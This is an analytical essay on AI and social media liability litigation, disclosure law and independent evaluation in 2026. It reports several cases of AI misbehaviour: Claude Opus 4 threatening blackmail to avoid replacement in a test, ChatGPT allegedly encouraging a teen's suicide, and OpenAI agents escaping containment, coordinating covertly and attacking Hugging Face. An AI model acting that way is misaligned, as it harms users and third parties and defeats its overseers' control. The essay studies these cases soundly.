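In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Meta alone takes in that much revenue in about a quarter of an hour. But thousands of other people had similar claims, and if 2,000 of them won the same amount, the total would be $12 billion.

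Both companies asked the judge to set the verdict aside, and on June 9 she refused. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, explains her reasoning. She had repeatedly told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for anything that Section 230 protects. She found "substantial evidence that plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of the content on it. The companies also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry. The judge replied that *Moody* had not dealt with harm from a platform's design. Meta expects an appeals court to reverse her decision.

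It has a reasonable argument there. An endless feed holds people's attention only if it contains something worth looking at, so the design may do no harm apart from the content. But two apps could show a girl the same posts, and only one might send alerts that wake her at midnight. Some features are easier to separate from content than others, and an appeals court could uphold liability for the alerts while rejecting it for the feed.

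A New Mexico jury had also found against Meta that month, in a case closer to the tobacco pattern because it was about deception. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that the jury set penalties of $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The total of $942 million is about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at around $60 billion. Meta said it would appeal.

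Biedscheid wrote that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. This finding is harder to reconcile with the research than the Los Angeles verdict is, because it concerns a whole population, and researchers have measured small average effects. A judge can make such a finding on a balance of probabilities, but scientists would want stronger evidence.

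Biedscheid also declined to order Meta to change its algorithms because he thought doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The judge in Los Angeles had let a jury award money for a harmful design. The two rulings are compatible, since damages leave a company free to decide how to fix its product, whereas an order would dictate how it presents other people's posts. Together, they suggest that courts may be able to make a company pay for a harmful design but not forbid it.

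### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 18, 2026, four states began a trial against Meta in Oakland, California. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and change its products to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

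Only $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. The full sum is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or about one month's revenue, and the guaranteed part is about 6%. Payments under the tobacco settlement averaged about $8 billion a year for 25 years, so the most Meta could owe equals about two years of those payments, or less after adjusting for inflation.

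The design terms may matter more than the money. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and they cannot use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) reports that Meta must stop sending them push notifications during school hours and offer a non-personalised feed. Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers by default, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and be able to distinguish children, teenagers and adults within a year.

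Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that sues technology companies, complained that it relies too heavily on parents. These criticisms are fair, but the settlement still contains several changes that the New Mexico judge had considered risky to impose. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers object to it for that reason, concerned that the states obtained by agreement what the Constitution would not have let them require.

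An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents. But the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see figures that could help show whether the two-hour limit works. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, made the companies put their documents online, where historians can study them.

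Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, objects to the way the last $5 billion works. Meta is in effect paying state officials a bounty to impose its terms on its competitors, and she has found no precedent for this. The tobacco settlement was loosely similar, since states could lose money if they failed to impose costs on cigarette makers outside the deal. TikTok then copied Meta's method, agreeing to pay Alabama $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. There is good reason to want rivals to join, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. But an attorney general who stands to gain from a company's preferred rules is badly placed to judge whether they are the right ones. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve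 itself.

### Is a chatbot a product or speech?

The plaintiffs' strategy against social media companies depends on separating a platform's design from its users' posts. A chatbot has no user posts, which makes Section 230 less of an obstacle for plaintiffs but creates other legal difficulties.

OpenAI could argue that Section 230 still covers ChatGPT's answers, because the model learned to write them from other people's text. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers this argument hard to sustain when the model produces new sentences that don't reproduce a particular source. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that the law might not cover such output. The defence would be stronger if a chatbot only quoted a web page, because a third party would have written the words. Boies Schiller Flexner also notes that Section 230 had not played a central role in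 the suits against AI companies by mid-2026.

The companies have relied more on the First Amendment, and courts considering that defense can look to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, since product liability law covers a book as an object but not the ideas in it. The judges contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, much like a compass.

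A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is similar to the encyclopedia in the 1991 case, but nothing in that case resembles a chatbot that remembers a lonely boy's troubles and asks him to come back tomorrow. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first important test case for companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that posed as a character from *Game of Thrones*.

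In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

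Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

Her distinction is also harder to apply to complaints about flattery. A company's training makes a model sycophantic, and a plaintiff can reasonably call that a design choice, but the flattery reaches the user only as sentences. A judge who treats those sentences as protected speech will have trouble letting a jury punish the training that produced them. If the judge instead treats the training as engineering, the court may end up regulating what a chatbot can say. Boies Schiller Flexner notes on one side that language models make statistical predictions and lack a speaker's intention to communicate, and on the other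 that people read the results for information and ideas, as they would read a human author.

States can avoid much of this problem. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and a company is plainly the speaker when it tells parents that its chatbot is safe. This is one reason the state suits concentrate on what OpenAI promised.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In November, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms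 of use.

If the Raines can prove that the messages were flagged, the flags are their strongest evidence that the company knew of the danger. In the cigarette cases, a company knew what its product did to smokers in general, but here the company's software allegedly detected a danger to one boy while he was still using the product.

Families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge make a related claim. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged killer's account, and staff had recommended intervening. The families have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty to people who were not its customers. California has recognised such a duty for psychotherapists since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman and later did. OpenAI is not a therapist, but its staff did have specific information about the user.

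Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a separate suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence would be weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case, but there is a serious practical argument for it. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 900 million users, it would flag about 9 million innocent people and at most 900 dangerous ones. A duty to call the police about every flag would be useless, so a workable duty would have to begin later, perhaps when a human reviewer concludes that the threat is real.

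On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Sam Altman personally. The suit has ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation and one for public nuisance (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), which is almost exactly what the government accused the cigarette makers of doing.

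The Florida Attorney General had much thinner evidence when he filed. In his *Complaint* (2026), his lawyers claim personal knowledge only of public statements by OpenAI and Altman. They plead everything else "upon information and belief", which means that the plaintiff thinks it is true and hopes to prove it later. They rely heavily on advertisements and press reports. For instance, they point out that OpenAI's adverts promoted ChatGPT for health questions and running a farm but did not mention that it makes mistakes.

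The internal OpenAI documents that Florida quotes came out in another lawsuit, which shows how evidence from one case can be used in the next. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a business, and at the trial in spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his diary. Florida quotes a 2017 entry about becoming a for-profit company, in which he wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all." The entry bears on whether OpenAI's founders were sincere about their mission, but not on whether they knew that ChatGPT was dangerous, since it did not exist until five years later.

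Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, collected children's data without proper consent, and used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT. They cite OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power for safety research as part of a false public image. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

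*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two months earlier. Good protections in October 2026 weaken the argument for a court order, though they don't answer claims about what the company told parents in 2024.

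California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been friendlier to OpenAI. In September 2025 he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over a different danger. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after assuring the public that it kept them under strict control.

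He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages, though companies with nothing to hide also fight subpoenas. Of all the suits, this one best fits the claim that an AI company knew about a danger and hid it, because he compares specific public assurances with specific events. But by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, it suggests poor monitoring more than concealment, and OpenAI may have been negligent rather than dishonest.

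| Case | Central allegation | What a court has decided | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A companion chatbot led a 14-year-old into dependence before his suicide | Claims about the app's design could proceed (May 2025) | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | No reported finding on the facts | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 |
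| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to act on a flagged account | No reported finding on the facts | Families are suing |
| *Florida v. OpenAI* | OpenAI and Altman misled the public about safety | No reported finding on the facts | Filed June 1, 2026; before a state court in October |
| Eight state suits | False safety claims, dependence, children's data | No reported finding on the facts | Filed October 14, 2026 |
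| *California v. OpenAI* | OpenAI misled the public about how it contained its agents | No reported finding on the facts | Filed in mid-November 2026 |

Private plaintiffs have also filed dozens of suits, many of which California's courts have combined into a single proceeding in San Francisco. The companies have changed their products without waiting for verdicts. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Lawsuits can therefore make a product safer even if the plaintiffs lose, though companies may also drop useful features because they fear a jury.

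### Did the chatbot cause it?

Lawyers for smokers had epidemiology on their side. If a hazard multiplies the risk of a disease by R, then, on simple assumptions, the share of exposed patients who would not have become ill without it is:

share caused = (R − 1) / R

Smokers get lung cancer roughly 20 times as often as non-smokers, so smoking causes about 95% of lung cancers among smokers. A jury can therefore be confident that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, even though nobody can trace the tumour to a particular cigarette. The share of cases caused by an exposure passes one half, the civil standard of "more likely than not", only when the exposure more than doubles the risk. If heavy use of an app raised the risk of depression by 20%, it would account for about 17% of cases among heavy users, which would not be enough on its own to win an individual case.

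Nobody has a reliable value of R for chatbots and suicide. Plaintiffs rely instead on transcripts, which are better evidence about one person than cigarette lawyers ever had. A jury can read what ChatGPT told Adam Raine and when. OpenAI disputes what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently or had not existed, and the transcripts cannot show that.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot told them, and it may have talked others out of suicide. The families of people it helped do not sue, so the court cases leave out those benefits. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of harm, but that does not excuse a company whose chatbot gave a suicidal boy dangerous advice.

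Causation may be easier to prove in cases about bad instructions. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, few steps separate the instructions from her death. OpenAI could still ask whether she had already decided to stop the medicine, what her doctors had told her, and whether she ignored a warning to consult them.

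State consumer protection claims mostly don't require proof that the company caused harm, and the New Mexico jury's verdict didn't rest on such proof. But a state that wants money to repair a public nuisance still has to connect the company to the damage.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Liability works by making a company expect to pay for the harm it does. Imagine that an AI company plans to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected bill is:

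1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The company bears one twentieth of the risk it creates. Suppose it could halve the danger by spending $2 billion on safety. This would prevent $5 billion in expected harm but reduce the company's expected bill by only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not do it. Executives have reasons for caution other than liability, since they live in the same world as everyone else.

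This already happens with smaller disasters. PG&E, a California power company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 when it faced an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims, and it later agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, half of it in shares. Courts also award damages after the event, which is tolerable for a fire but useless for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, even if nobody acted maliciously. The company would then pay for the large risk while it was still solvent. In the example above, the company leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm out of its calculation. If the same model also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing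 a minor accident of the same kind, a court could make up for this by awarding $95 billion in punitive damages after that accident.

The idea is ingenious and would reward companies for preventing the accidents that precede a disaster, but it has serious problems. If the minor accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 950 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple are constitutional. In 2007, in a case that a smoker's widow brought against Philip Morris, it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Courts might treat Weil's award differently because it would be for a risk rather than for harm already done to others. But they would still have to put a number on a catastrophe that never happened, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.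 A catastrophe may also happen without a smaller accident first, especially if a model behaves well until it can do great damage.

Weil and others would also require AI companies to carry insurance. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect a company's laboratories and charge more for careless work, as fire insurers do with factories. In 1957 the United States set up private insurance for nuclear plants, with the government covering further losses. Amendments in 1975 added a pool to which all reactor owners must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. Together the insurance and the pool now provide about $16 billion. The same law caps the owners' liability, which critics consider a subsidy.

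The payout would do little about the largest risks. Requiring an AI company to hold $50 billion of insurance on top of its own assets would raise the expected bill in the example by only $0.05 billion. The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends mainly on insurers' inspections. Insurers inspect well when they have long records of past losses, but they have no such records for AI disasters.

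Liability bills in Congress would mostly help with ordinary harms. The AI LEAD Act, which Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would settle nationwide the question that Judge Conway answered for one case. Companies could still raise the First Amendment, which no statute can override. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January 2027.

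The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would clearly benefit, because it never agreed to OpenAI's terms and would not have to argue about whether an experimental model is a product. The rule might discourage small developers, who could not survive one large claim, while a giant company would treat the same claim as a business expense. It would also not close the gap between $0.5 billion and $10 billion. The draft's government evaluators and limits on how fast capabilities grow are better suited to that problem, because they would apply before any damage occurs.

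The four nonprofits that sued AI companies in November 2026 are also asking a court to act in advance. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask California's courts to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and their main evidence of the danger is what the companies' own executives have said. Such an order would not depend on what a company can afford to pay. But the nonprofits must first show that they themselves lost money or property, as California requires of private plaintiffs under this law. A single judge would then have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is too much, which Congress has not yet voted on.

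## Disclosure: what AI companies publish and what they must publish

The four nonprofits can use AI executives' own warnings as evidence. Nobody suing a cigarette maker in 1954 could use similar warnings from tobacco executives. AI companies have published a lot about the dangers of their models, so anyone who accuses them of concealment has to identify what they left out or published too late.

### What the companies publish

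Leading developers usually publish a system card (or model card) with each new model, reporting the tests they ran and the problems they found. Some of the results are embarrassing. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described an invented scenario in which the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of trials it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude would do this in a real office. In 1983, by contrast, Philip Morris made a staff scientist, Victor DeNoble, withdraw a paper on rats that pressed levers to get nicotine.

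Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers from all its models together. The second came out in August 2026 and was 186 pages long. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against its wishes in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic could probably have hidden the classifier gap by leaving it out of the report.

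OpenAI made several admissions in 2026. In July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways its tests had missed, and that it had paused staff access to the model. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would pause some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the safeguards it now uses.

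### Late, missing and softened reports

Microsoft never published an explanation of Bing Chat's threats to users in 2023, and other companies have since published model cards late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish its card. People were using both models in the meantime. But nobody has shown that either company was withholding a dangerous test result, and haste explains the delays at least as well as concealment does.

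In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. Executives told the staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024. The executives did not disclose the breach because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably not working for a foreign government. The information they withheld was about a security failure, though, not evidence that ChatGPT harmed its users.

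OpenAI disclosed information faster, but still incompletely, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff described part of the attack at a security conference on August 5. Nearly two weeks later, the company had still not told the public what it had asked the agents to do, or whether it knew that they had attacked other companies (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It had also not named the four other services they broke into. On August 26, two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Companies often need weeks to reconstruct a complicated breach, and an outside account within two months is quick by the standards of tobacco and oil. But California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has withheld details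 of other incidents.

Meta and Anthropic disclosed security incidents that summer too. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta reported that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, after an outside testing company set up a test wrongly.

The clearest difference between an AI company's public and private statements about risk is small. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated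 a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. Exxon did the reverse by publicly stressing uncertainty that its scientists considered small. Anthropic's estimate matters because faster research leaves everyone less time to prepare for more capable models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had voluntarily given METR the private report, without which nobody outside the company could have compared the private and public versions.

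### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and never release some of them. This can hide how fast AI is progressing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed of progress since October 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Including them also makes it untenable to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, as someone who looked only at the public models could.

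Outsiders also cannot tell which tests a company decided not to run, or what its researchers told executives in a meeting. Even a complete set of internal documents would not show this if nobody wrote it down.

### Why companies avoid writing things down

Suppose an engineer suspects that a chatbot's memory makes lonely users more dependent on it. She could tell her manager over lunch, which would leave no written record whether he fixed the problem or ignored it. But if she emails him and he ignores it, a lawyer may read that email to a jury five years later. Casper and colleagues quote advice from the legal website FindLaw that warns companies about such emails. According to the advice, an engineer who writes one thinks she is helping but may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

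They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, as an example of what can go wrong for a company. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank could rupture in a rear collision. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned, and the judge cut this to $3.5 million.

The incentive applies to tests as well as emails. If a company has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit, and a bad test result would add $50 million to the verdict, recording that result costs it $5 million on average. A company that cared only about money might prefer not to know. The law reduces this incentive somewhat, because makers can also be liable for failing to warn of dangers they should have known about. But a plaintiff will find it harder to prove what a company should have known than to produce an email showing what it knew.

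Casper and colleagues would solve this with process regulation that makes the documents compulsory. Of their 15 objectives, nine cover what developers must document. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks, have an outside body do the same, and explain how they would reduce the risks and shut a model down. They would also record their security measures and computing power, and keep reporting on how people use a model after its release. Two more objectives are meant to stop the paperwork from becoming perfunctory. The public would get redacted copies while the authorities got complete ones, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining four would create government AI institutes, label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report serious incidents.

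In February 2025 the United States fully met only one of the 15 objectives, which it met by having a government AI institute. The European Union met nine. No country or bloc in the comparison let courts compare developers' documents in the way Casper and colleagues proposed.

Casper and colleagues answer the objections about burden and stricter rules later on, but a documentation law also faces a problem with legal privilege. A company can have its lawyers commission a sensitive study and then claim that the results are confidential legal advice. The tobacco industry's lawyers took part in its "special projects", and Judge Kessler found that the companies had abused this privilege to hide research. A documentation law therefore needs to specify which test results a company must hand over, whoever ordered the tests.

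Compulsory documents could also make honest companies easier to sue than vague ones. In American aviation, the regulator encourages honesty by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA. A similar waiver might produce franker reports from AI engineers. But it should cover only regulators' penalties, because keeping the reports out of court would deprive injured families of some of their best evidence.

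Some companies now ask for rules of this kind. On September 28, 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to document safety before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star", which stops short of a promise to meet that standard.

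### The rules on disclosure

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

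New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents. The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

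| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used internally | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework and model reports | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
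| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This addresses the tobacco problem, because California no longer needs to show that a consumer relied on the statement or suffered harm. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine.

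SB 53 has a gap in its rules for reporting incidents. A developer must report that it lost control of a model if somebody died or was injured. Otherwise, it generally has to report only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company with no reported injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on whether the agents' secret message board counts as that kind of deception. The European code explicitly covers cyberattacks and gives companies five days to report them, but it is unclear how far it applies to an experimental model that nobody in Europe can buy.

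OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own policy, which may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond the law. Keeping the two separate is reasonable because legal definitions change slowly. But readers need both documents to know what OpenAI has promised, and only some of those promises are legally binding.

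When a company sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors who lose money sue if the registration statement left out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and of models that conceal their objectives.

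Courts have also begun to let investors sue companies that describe an existing problem as only a possibility. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that misuse of its users' data could damage its business, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without deciding the question. An AI company would therefore take a legal risk if it warned that its models "could" escape a test environment when one already had.

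Securities disclosure rules protect shareholders. A company has to disclose a danger to other people in its prospectus only if it might matter to investors, and a privately held company need not publish a prospectus. A company can also satisfy the law with a general warning of human extinction, without publishing the test results that would help readers judge how likely it is.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

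A company can let outsiders read its confidential evidence and publish what they conclude. METR has done this at Anthropic since 2025, when it reviewed a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage human efforts. In early 2026 it reviewed another risk report's section on AI that automates research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

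METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this to Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR found that redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, with exceptions it noted.

The next assessment was more thorough but gave readers less evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

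In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details were confidential and might help its competitors go faster. This is a serious reason and may even be a safety one, since publishing ways to speed up research would help every company go faster. But it also covers commercial secrets that Anthropic would want to keep anyway. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

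Anthropic announced more permanent access for evaluators on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in its offices using company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within categories set in advance, and that it decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, which is valuable because readers at least learn how much they are taking on trust.

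In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

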